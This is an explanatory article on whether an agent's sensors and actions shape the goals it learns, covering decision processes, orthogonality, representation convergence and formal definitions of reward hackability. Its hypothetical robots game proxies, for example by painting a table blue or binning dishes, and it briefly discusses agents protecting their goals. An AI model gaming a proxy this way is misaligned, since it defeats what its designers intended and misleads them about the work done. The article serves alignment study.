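# Whether an agent's action and observation interface shapes the goals it learns

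## What is an agent's interface, and what would it mean for it to shape a goal?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that can run commands on a computer are all agents. An agent's interface with the rest of the world is the set of encodings in which it receives observations and sends out actions. A chess program receives a board position and returns a move. A robot receives camera images and joint angles and returns voltages. Tools and file access are also part of the interface.

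Agents also have goals, at least in the loose sense that their behaviour tends towards some outcomes and away from others. AI alignment is the field that tries to make those outcomes the ones people intended. A better camera or a stronger arm can help an agent pursue its goal. Whether it can also change the goal of an agent that learns its behaviour depends on what "goal" means. The word covers several things that need not match, and some formal vocabulary keeps them separate.

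### Decision processes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, combines the rule and the reward into one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future.

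One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. In either state it can search for cans or wait, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The example is small because its designers let the robot distinguish only two levels of charge and made "search" a single action rather than several thousand motor commands.

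A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. The return is usually a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward that arrives after k steps is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number a little below one.

Most agents do not observe the full state. In a partially observable MDP, the world has a hidden state and the agent gets only an observation that depends on it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. Such an agent needs memory. Ideally it would keep a probability for every possible state and update these by Bayes' rule after each observation, but Murphy describes the exact computation as "wildly intractable", so real agents use approximations.

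*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, the actions and the observations, each with at least two members. An agent is a function from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability for each next action, and an environment is a function from such histories to a probability for each next observation. This definition is general enough to cover a simple interface to an enormous environment. In an example from *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021), an agent uses the World Wide Web, with keystrokes and mouse movements as its actions and the pixels on a monitor as its observations.

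### Choosing the encodings chooses the problem

Once a designer has chosen how to encode an agent's states and actions, and which part of the world to connect the agent to, the world determines the dynamics. One could find out what follows a given action in a given state by trying it. The claim that a kitchen robot faces a million different kinds of broken plate, for example, is a claim about the encoding, and one can check whether different plates produce different inputs to the robot. If the inputs omit something that affects what happens next, the process is partially observable, and the same reasoning applies. The encoding also limits which goals can be defined over the encoded states, since a reward function cannot treat two outcomes differently if the encoding merges them.

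This only moves the arbitrariness back a step, into the choice of encoding. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* asks where a driver's actions begin: at the pedals and steering wheel, at the torque on the tyres, at the twitches of the driver's muscles, or at the decision where to go. Each answer gives a legitimate decision problem with the same car on the same road. But once an engineer has built a particular driving system, which of these problems it faces is a matter of fact. That fact matters for anything one wants to prove about the system's optimal behaviour, including arguments that optimal policies tend to seek power.

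The chapter also draws the boundary inside a robot's body. It counts the robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because it treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. The computation of reward is outside too. By this rule, fitting a new arm changes the agent's environment but not the agent, so one can speak of the same agent with a different interface.

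*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) varies the encoding of observations while holding the learning algorithm fixed. The paper uses "interface" to mean the observations and the reward, but not the actions, and describes the pair as inducing the decision process that the agent experiences. A language model wrote candidate programs for both, and the researchers kept the ones whose agents succeeded most often. On a task of placing one object beside another in a small grid, agents with raw observations and a specially evolved reward succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 99% when the observations were evolved too. On a harder task across several rooms, the rates were 1% and 85%. A good reward can therefore be nearly useless when the observations are poorly encoded. However, the experiments measured only success at a fixed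 task, so they do not show what the unsuccessful agents were pursuing, if anything.

### Reward, proxy and learned goal

The textbook's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This is too coarse for alignment, because "goal" could refer to at least three things.

The true reward measures what the designer wants. Often nobody can compute it, so designers use a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even when this loses the game. Here, capturing pieces is a proxy for the true reward, winning. The learned goal is the outcome that a trained agent steers towards across varied situations, whatever its designers wanted or rewarded.

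We can describe an agent's learned goals without assuming anything about what goes on inside it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) calls behaviour "consistent with a goal" if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. The agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it. Several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) offers a statistical test of whether an agent's behaviour is better explained as pursuing some reward function or as that of a "device" following a fixed rule with no aim. If the agent's trajectories are more probable under the goal-directed explanation, one can then infer which reward function best accounts for them.

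Two kinds of failure follow from these distinctions. In reward hacking, an agent scores highly on the proxy but does badly by the true reward. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin was always at the end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes reward hacking to a wrong specification, and goal misgeneralisation to one so loose that more than one goal fits the training data.

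Reward hacking already involves the interface. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces it to flawed scoring rules and environments with loopholes, and calls the boundary between these two sources fuzzy because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task. A designer who finds an agent cheating can therefore rewrite the reward or remove the action that makes the cheating possible.

### Three claims about one kitchen

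Suppose the designers of a kitchen robot want it to wash the dishes and put them away in the cupboard. Checking the cupboard is awkward, so they reward the robot when the sink is empty. The robot's interface might affect the goal it learns in three different ways.

The first possibility is that the robot's arm is too weak to lift the dishes, so they stay in the sink and the robot does badly at any goal that involves moving them. A stronger arm would solve the problem. The *capability claim* is that the interface limits what an agent can do about a goal it already has, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

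Suppose the robot now has a stronger arm and can open the bin. Washing and stacking the dishes takes twenty steps, throwing them away takes three, and the robot gets a single reward of 1 when the sink is empty. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, washing is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and using the bin is worth 0.99³, or about 0.97. Washing was the best policy while the bin was locked, but throwing the dishes away is now better, even though the designers have not changed the reward. The *incentive claim* is that the interface changes which behaviour earns the most under a fixed reward. It does not depend on anything the robot has learned, and would hold equally for a planning program with the reward function written into it.

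In the remaining case, the bin is locked again and two robots are trained that differ only in their cameras. One camera shows the whole kitchen. The other shows only the sink, so it is an observation bottleneck, meaning a restriction on which features of the world reach the decision process. Both robots learn to wash the dishes and stack them, and both earn full reward. When the job is finished, the first robot sees an empty sink and a full cupboard, and it might learn to pursue either, while the second sees only the bare steel of the sink. Training would plausibly leave the two robots with different goals. The *learned-goal claim* is that the interface changes which goal training instils.

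The story by itself is only plausible. The robot with the narrow view may remember its own arm movements, which would give it some indirect information about where the dishes went. The robot with the wide view may still learn to aim for an empty sink, since that is what earns the reward. A learned goal that differs from the reward can also be better than one that matches it. The narrow camera favours the empty sink, which is what the designers rewarded, but a robot that learned to aim for a full cupboard would be closer to what they wanted.

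An interface determines a policy set, which is all the policies an agent could carry out through it. Removing an action or an observation shrinks the set, in the second case because no policy can respond to differences the agent cannot observe. The capability claim is that the highest true reward any policy in the set can attain depends on the interface. The incentive claim is that, for a fixed proxy, the highest-scoring policy depends on the interface, even if every interface compared allows the policy the designers wanted. The learned-goal claim is that the outcome an agent steers towards depends on the interface it had during training, even when the reward and the interface used after training are held fixed.

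### The interface swap

The claims are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because an agent usually works through the interface it trained with. If a robot that trained with an open bin throws the dishes away, the cause could be that the bin is open now or that it was open during training. Experimenters can separate the two with an interface swap, either by training agents under different interfaces and comparing them under the same one, or by moving a single trained agent to a new interface.

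Take robots that all know how to wash dishes and how to use a bin, and vary when the bin is open:

| Bin in training | Bin at test | If behaviour follows the interface in use | If behaviour follows the training interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | Washes | Washes |
| Open | Open | Throws away | Throws away |
| Locked | Open | Throws away | Washes |
| Open | Locked | Washes | Tries the lid, or dumps the dishes elsewhere |

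Only the lower two rows distinguish between the claims. Behaviour that follows the interface in use at test time supports either the capability claim or the incentive claim. Checking whether the robot still washes dishes when the bin is locked can usually settle which. If it does, it already had the ability, which favours the incentive claim. Behaviour that follows the interface used in training supports the learned-goal claim.

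An agent can carry something over from training that falls short of a goal. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers renamed the actions available to language-model agents but left the tasks, the effects of the actions and their written descriptions unchanged. One of the models, AgentLM-14b, had been trained on recorded transcripts of a stronger model at work. On a simulated shopping site, it scored 61.2 with the original action names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had not had this training, scored 46 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols. Some of the fine-tuned agents kept calling actions by names that no longer existed. They had learned a habit of phrasing from the training interface, but nothing in the scores suggests that they had come to want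 different purchases.

We also need to rule out cases where the agent simply stops working. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had trained by following an expert partner through a course of coloured spheres. When they turned its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This failure revealed nothing about its goal, because the agent was no longer doing anything competently. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before but followed the partner into one penalty after another, which is some evidence of what it had learned to pursue.

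The same caution applies to the two cameras. A robot that trained with the narrow view and is then given the wide one may be confused by the unfamiliar images, so if it stands still, the experimenter can't tell why. In a better test, the experimenter lets both robots get used to the wide view, without any reward that could teach them a new goal, and then puts an empty tub beside the sink. A robot that steers towards an empty sink has a reason to drop the dishes in the tub, while one that steers towards a full cupboard has a reason to carry them past the tub. The experimenter can then move the tub or block the way to the cupboard, and see whether each robot finds another route to the same result.

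## Why might sensors and effectors be thought irrelevant to alignment?

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room warm. With a mechanical hand it turns up the thermostat, with a phone line it calls the caretaker, and with a network connection it sends a command to the boiler. We can predict from the goal that the room will end up warm, whichever of these the agent has. On this view, sensors and effectors (the parts an agent acts with) only connect a goal to the world, so alignment researchers can study the goal and leave the sensors and effectors to engineers.

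Someone who thinks sensors and effectors are irrelevant to alignment can accept the capability claim. They can also accept the incentive claim, since a planner with different actions available will naturally choose different ones. They have to reject only the learned-goal claim. The independence of goals and intelligence supports their view, as do a theorem about relabelled decision problems and evidence that capable learners form the same picture of the world however they observe it. The writers who come closest to this view each support one part of it, well short of the whole.

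### Orthogonality

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent could be brilliant and care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an agent that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

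The orthogonality thesis relates goals to intelligence, and sensors and effectors are neither. Bostrom comes closest to treating them as irrelevant in his discussion of self-preservation. Software agents can switch bodies or copy themselves, so they may have little reason to protect a particular body. They have more reason to protect their final goals, because an agent that still has its goals tomorrow is more likely to achieve them. However, this argument starts from an agent that already has its goals. A footnote adds that orthogonality concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence the goal of their choice.

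Armstrong defends a narrower version of this view in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average person, then allows the tasks to be limited to those an AI could do over the internet, "to avoid worrying about robot bodies". This limit is part of a definition of intelligence and has no bearing on where goals come from.

Armstrong's main argument is that denying orthogonality requires extraordinary claims. Anyone who says that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal must also hold that a society with a million years and vast resources could not build such an agent, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one. He concludes that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. He does not argue that goals and intelligence vary freely in any dynamical sense. In practice, he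 writes, a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, perhaps by having them interact with certain people in certain situations, and these methods will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. He also sets aside the symbol grounding problem (how an agent's internal symbols come to be about things in the world), which is one of the places where one would expect sensors to matter.

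*A rant against robots*, a forum post, asks readers to stop picturing robots when they think of AI. It argues that people can unplug a robot but not a recommendation system that runs in several data centres, and that nobody could check the output of YouTube's system, which it puts at millions of recommendations a minute. These reasons suggest that some interfaces are more dangerous than others, so they hardly show that interfaces are irrelevant. In the comments, one reader objects that people may develop their moral instincts by learning, as babies, to control their own bodies. The response was that embodiment does not seem very relevant to modelling the world or planning, but these are capabilities, so it does not address the point about moral instincts.

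### When a change of interface changes nothing

In one case the irrelevance view is provably right, at least about optimal behaviour. Suppose a map f sends each state s of a decision process to a state f(s) of another, and for each state a map gₛ sends the available actions to actions in the other process. In the sense that Ravindran and Barto gave the term, the maps form an MDP homomorphism if they preserve rewards and transitions. *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* writes the conditions as:

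R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

T′(f(s), gₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ T(s, a, s″), summed over every state s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

R is the reward and T is the probability of a transition. If all the maps are one-to-one, the sum has a single term and the processes are isomorphic, meaning they are the same process under different names.

In one example, a floor has four tiles, with a charger on the bottom-right tile. A robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the charger, which ends the run, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One robot receives a letter for each tile and sends directions. Another receives a number for each tile and sends colours, with red wired to move it right and blue to move it down.

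| Tile | Robot with letters and directions | Robot with numbers and colours | Best expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | At A, go right or down | At 3, send red or blue | 0.9 |
| Top right | At B, go down | At 1, send blue | 1 |
| Bottom left | At C, go right | At 4, send red | 1 |

Anyone with the dictionary can translate one robot's best policy into the other's.

A homomorphism can also merge states. B and C are both one step from the charger, so f can send both to "near" and A to "far". The action maps can then turn "down from B" and "right from C" into a single action, "approach". The condition on transitions holds. For example, T′(far, approach, near) = T(A, right, B) + T(A, right, C) = 1 + 0 = 1.

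To see why optimal policies survive the merger, write V′(y) for the best expected return from state y in the smaller process, and give each original state s the value V′(f(s)). Then

maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V′(f(s′))] = max_b [R′(f(s), b) + γ Σ T′(f(s), b, y) V′(y)] = V′(f(s))

The first equality holds because merged states share a value, so their probabilities can be added, and because every action b in the smaller process corresponds to some action in the original. The values then satisfy the Bellman equation, which requires each state's value to equal the highest available sum of reward and discounted future value. That equation has only one solution when γ is below one, so these are the optimal values of the original process. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) calls this optimal value equivalence. Taking, in each state, any action that corresponds to the best one in the smaller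 process gives an optimal policy for the original process.

The result depends on merging actions along with states. The mechanism that carries out "approach" still needs information to choose between moving the robot down and moving it right. Suppose the designers merge the observations of B and C but leave the robot with its four direction commands. If the robot starts on one of these tiles at random and has no memory, its best policy is to choose down or right with equal probability at every step, which lowers its expected return from 1 to about 0.91. This interface has lost information that the robot needed, and the theorem no longer applies.

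The guarantee also covers only one reward at a time, which matters more for alignment. Suppose the designers want the robot to keep off a rug on the top-right tile, but they reward it only for reaching the charger. The merged process preserves everything relevant to that proxy, but it loses a distinction that matters to the true reward. From the far corner, "approach" now covers both a move onto the rug and a move around it. A designer who checks an interface only against the proxy can miss such a loss.

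Even a perfect relabelling doesn't determine what a learner will do. From the top-left tile, going right and going down are equally good. The theorem shows that they remain so after relabelling, but not which one the learner will choose. That depends on its inductive biases, which lead it to one of the many solutions that fit its data. A learner that stores a separate number for each state and action, and breaks ties at random, will learn equally well under either set of labels. A neural network generalises from each input to similar ones, and relabelling can change which inputs are similar. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* builds known symmetries into the network, which would be unnecessary if ordinary networks respected them automatically.

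The theorem also does not determine which goal a network will learn. If the charger is always in the bottom-right corner during training, a robot that aims for the charger and one that aims for the corner both behave optimally, under either set of labels. They behave differently once someone moves the charger. Experiments on a robot arm with two equally informative observation spaces address this case directly.

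### Do capable learners form the same picture of the world?

Most pairs of real interfaces are not relabellings of each other. A camera and a microphone, for example, miss different things. Someone who thinks interfaces are irrelevant to alignment can reply that these differences matter less as learners improve, because better learners can work out the same facts from different evidence.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gives a reason to think sensors and effectors might be irrelevant to alignment. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of agents in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they come from information that stays relevant far from its source. The mathematics so far concerns the last claim. Wentworth's "telephone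 theorem" shows that, in a world where things interact only with their neighbours, the only information still relevant at a great distance is information that is preserved almost perfectly along the way. For example, noise wipes out the details of how individual molecules move, but every part of a gear carries information about how fast the gear is turning. People care about trees and windows rather than quantum fields, so if the hypothesis is right, human values involve concepts that an AI could acquire through many different sensors.

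Wentworth does not claim to have proved this about agents. He points out that an agent could behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, so optimality alone does not produce shared concepts. He expects the extra pressure towards shared concepts to come from a bias towards solutions that still work when the data or parameters change slightly. An agent's position also matters. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagines a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the residents' heart rates. Wentworth agrees that different directions can yield different abstractions. An agent's sensors help determine which broadcast it receives.

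The empirical counterpart comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024), which proposes that neural networks' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes from that input. The paper found that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike. Images and text are very different observations, so this is the kind of evidence the irrelevance view needs.

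*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the trend is an artefact of network size. Some similarity measures add up the relationships between every coordinate of one representation and every coordinate of the other. For unrelated random representations with d₁ and d₂ standardised coordinates, measured on n inputs, the expected sum of squared covariances is d₁d₂/(n − 1), so wider networks look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that those given to the two networks no longer corresponded, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

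After this correction, convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs near each other, though not at the same distances. Chance can't easily explain this overlap. In a set of 1,001 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model would overlap with those in an unrelated model by only 1% on average.

Researchers still disagree about the evidence for convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the global trend may have vanished because of how the correction treats the maximum over layers, and consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence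 for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, came closer to varying an agent's interface. They trained networks to predict how actions would change a camera's view in five simulated environments, including mazes, a pushing task and a rope. The predictors shared a design, but each received its images through a different fixed encoder. Predictors with two of the encoders, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar over training to a reference model with a third, DINOv2. Similarity usually dropped at the start of training and then often recovered, so the predictors did not simply inherit it from the encoders.

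All three of those encoders are transformers. A predictor whose encoder was a ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained dissimilar to the others throughout. Planning with it succeeded only 26% of the time on the pushing task, compared with 90% for the reference model. A defender could say that it was not yet capable enough to converge, but that may not fully explain the difference, because Li and colleagues found that similarity was partly independent of planning skill.

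There is also a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, consider an agent that can follow instructions to reach a series of up to n sub-goals, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy contains an estimate of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

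One extracts the estimate by offering the agent choices between two incompatible sub-goals. A competent agent tends to choose the one it is more likely to achieve, so one can infer the transition's probability from enough of these choices. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that performs perfectly on sequences of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07, falling to at most 0.007 with 10,001 sub-goals.

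Any two such agents in the same environment must therefore hold much the same predictive information, however they were built. But the proof does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole environment, so it does not cover the interfaces in dispute, which hide part of it.

Two agents could agree completely about the world and still have different goals. An arsonist and a firefighter, for example, need much the same understanding of fire. In the theorem, the goal is an input, so the agent can use the same knowledge to follow one instruction and later its opposite. Richens and colleagues compare their result with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. It would not need the policy if the model alone determined the goal.

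The two main arguments for the irrelevance view, orthogonality and convergence, are hard to combine. Orthogonality separates goals from knowledge, so someone who accepts it cannot argue that agents with the same knowledge will have the same goals. Convergence could show only that agents with different interfaces acquire the concepts for the same range of goals. A narrow sensor would then not put the intended goal out of reach, but training might still instil a different one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions even the shared concepts, arguing that similar internal structure may reflect spurious correlations and does not show that two models represent the same thing unless we have a criterion for what a representation is about.

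### Objections from embodied cognition

Other critics deny that minds can be separated so cleanly from bodies. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists "Intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies in AI research. She cites neuroscientific evidence that the structures behind thought are closely linked to those behind sensing and movement, and psychological evidence that many abstract concepts are based on bodily ones. Human intelligence appears to be a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and common sense. Mitchell concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality that could be given any goal.

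This evidence comes from humans, so it may not apply to other kinds of minds. Bostrom regards human minds as a small cluster in a much larger space of possible minds. Language models have also acquired considerable intelligence without a body, although this does not show that their goals are independent of how they acquired that intelligence.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think a body matters because it is fragile. The world can damage an embodied agent's sensors, effectors or policy, and can leave it permanently unable to act. Such an agent has reason to keep its options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so it may have reason to look after them too. But this looks like what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue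 the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive. An agent that protects others because it needs them could still have almost any final goal.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also emphasises vulnerability, and doubts that a robot body would supply it, since robots consist of inert material and need only electricity. He nevertheless rejects orthogonality for language models, arguing that an agent that kept knowledge and values apart would have to search through far too many possible courses of action. A chess game with 30 options at each of 60 turns allows 30⁶⁰ sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸. Language models avoid this search by going straight to plausible continuations. They learn what is plausible from human writing, and absorb human values along with it.

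On this account, a language model's values come from its training text, so the argument gives little reason to think sensors matter. Heylighen also holds that language models take their goals from their users' prompts. If so, the same knowledge can serve many different goals, which is close to what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) makes the argument that bears most directly on learned goals, which is that a body shapes which similarities an agent treats as relevant. A thing is "graspable" or "climbable" only for an agent with suitable limbs. A learner that generalises by similarity might therefore draw different lessons from the same reward if it had a different body. Rafiee and Sutton acknowledge that they have not yet made their ideas testable, and they ask whether a software agent with tools would count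 as embodied. A defender of the view that sensors and effectors are irrelevant can answer that a capable learner will eventually notice distinctions that its body does not use. That leaves open whether its goals will depend on those distinctions, and whether a goal survives a move from one robot body to another.

### From possible goals to learned goals

Defenders of orthogonality can answer most of these critics by insisting that the thesis is only about which agents could exist. But read this way, orthogonality does not give the irrelevance view the support it seemed to. The irrelevance view is that changing an agent's interface, while holding the rest of its training fixed, will not change the goal it learns. That could be false for every robot anyone builds even if orthogonality is true and every goal belongs to some possible intelligent agent.

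Orthogonality makes it more important to ask whether the interface shapes goals. If high intelligence forced all agents towards the same goal, changing the camera could not have a lasting effect on what a highly intelligent agent wanted. If intelligence doesn't determine the goal, something else must, and the candidates include the reward, the training data, the learner's biases and the interface. A kitchen robot that aims for an empty sink and one that aims for a full cupboard could be equally intelligent. By Armstrong's reasoning, some pattern of reinforcement learning would produce each, but producing the second may require a camera that can see the cupboard.

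## Does the set of available actions decide whether a proxy can be gamed?

Suppose a robot's designers want it to gather four blue blocks onto a table. They can't easily count the blocks, so they reward the robot for the amount of blue in a camera's view of the table. The robot has only a gripper. If it gathers n blocks, it scores n on both this proxy and the true reward, which is the number of blocks on the table. The two rewards are equal whatever the robot does, so no amount of training on the proxy will teach it to raise the proxy without raising the true reward.

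The designers then add a brush and a pot of blue paint. The robot has time either to gather the blocks or to paint the table, but not both:

| Policy | Tool | Proxy: blue in view | True reward: blocks gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 0 | 0 |
| Gather two blocks | Gripper | 2 | 2 |
| Gather all four | Gripper | 4 | 4 |
| Paint the table | Brush | 10 | 0 |

Painting now scores highest on the proxy, although the reward, the camera and the learning algorithm have not changed. This supports the incentive claim, as the unlocked bin did in the kitchen.

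But the proxy was perfect when the agent had only a gripper, and few real proxies are perfect under any set of actions. It is harder to say whether removing actions can make an imperfect proxy safe.

### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that makes the question precise. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a policy set and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

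J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy J₁ and a true reward J₂ are hackable if the set of policies contains a π and a π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂. Otherwise they are unhackable. They are unhackable for an uninteresting reason if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. They are also unhackable if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order. The blue-blocks rewards are equivalent when the robot has only a gripper. With the brush they are hackable, because switching policies can raise the proxy from 4 to 10 and lower the true reward from 4 to 0.

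If a pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, adding more policies to the set doesn't remove that pair. Adding actions can therefore make a proxy hackable but can never make a hackable proxy unhackable, as long as the old actions still work as they did.

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted room is worth no more than either room it counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but lower on the true reward (1 versus 2).

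We can fix the attic proxy by locking the kitchen. The robot can then clean the attic, the bedroom, both or neither, and switching from one of these options to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. However, locking the kitchen also reduces the highest true reward the robot can earn from 3 to 2.

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Suppose the designers of the block-gathering robot put eight more blocks in the next room and give the robot a trolley, so that it has time to gather all twelve. Gathering twelve blocks scores 12 on both rewards, which beats painting, so a robot that maximises the proxy will now do what its designers wanted. The proxy is still hackable, because the robot could switch from gathering four blocks to painting. Extra actions can remove the incentive to exploit a proxy, but they cannot make it unhackable.

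### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

The proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom was unhackable above, where each robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

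Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy set contains every stochastic policy, meaning every rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, then a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward can be gamed unless the two rewards are equivalent. This is true in every finite decision process, whatever its actions do.

The reason is that expected return is linear in how often an agent does things. Write F(s, a) for a policy's discounted visit count, which is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The policy's return under a reward R is

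J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

If a robot flips a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected visit counts are halfway between those of the two policies, and so is its expected return under any reward function.

The proof is short for agents that can make such an initial random choice. If two rewards are non-trivial and unhackable, some policy must be best under both rewards and some policy must be worst under both. At the start, the agent can pick the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this mixture passes through every possible return under each reward.

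Any other policy π has the same return as some mixture λ = α under the first reward and some mixture λ = β under the second. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the rewards are hackable, which contradicts the assumption. α and β must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

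Skalse and colleagues need a different proof for agents that choose their actions afresh in each state, because these agents cannot always make a single random choice and stick to it. The proof covers any policy set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Examples include all policies whose proxy return is within a fixed distance of the best, and all policies that are nearly deterministic. So the theorem still applies even if a designer assumes that training will produce a good policy, or one that rarely acts at random.

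Finite policy sets are different, and the deterministic policies of a finite decision process always form one. With ten states, there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) such policies if the agent has two actions and 3¹⁰ (59,049) if it has three. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

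This is because, if the true reward is gradually changed until it reverses the order of two policies, those policies must tie before they swap. With finitely many policies, there is a first moment when any of them tie, and the altered reward at that moment has lost a distinction without reversing one. With a continuous range of policies, some pair of very similar policies reverses as soon as the reward changes direction. However, the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be safe.

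If an agent can randomise, removing actions makes a proxy unhackable only if it makes the proxy trivial or equivalent to the true reward. Taking away the brush does this, but locking the kitchen does not. With the kitchen locked, a robot that always cleans the bedroom and cleans the attic half the time still scores higher on the true reward than one that cleans only the attic, but lower on the proxy.

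This definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. With the kitchen locked, any change that raises the attic proxy lowers the true reward by less than one room, if at all, so a designer might well accept the risk. The definition also counts behaviour that nobody expects training to discover, such as a dishwashing robot that does badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward because it solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should weigh each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

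### The shape of the policy set

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) come closer to this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* by studying what happens along the path training takes. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners are deterministic policies. Its dimension is |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so each extra action adds as many dimensions as there are states.

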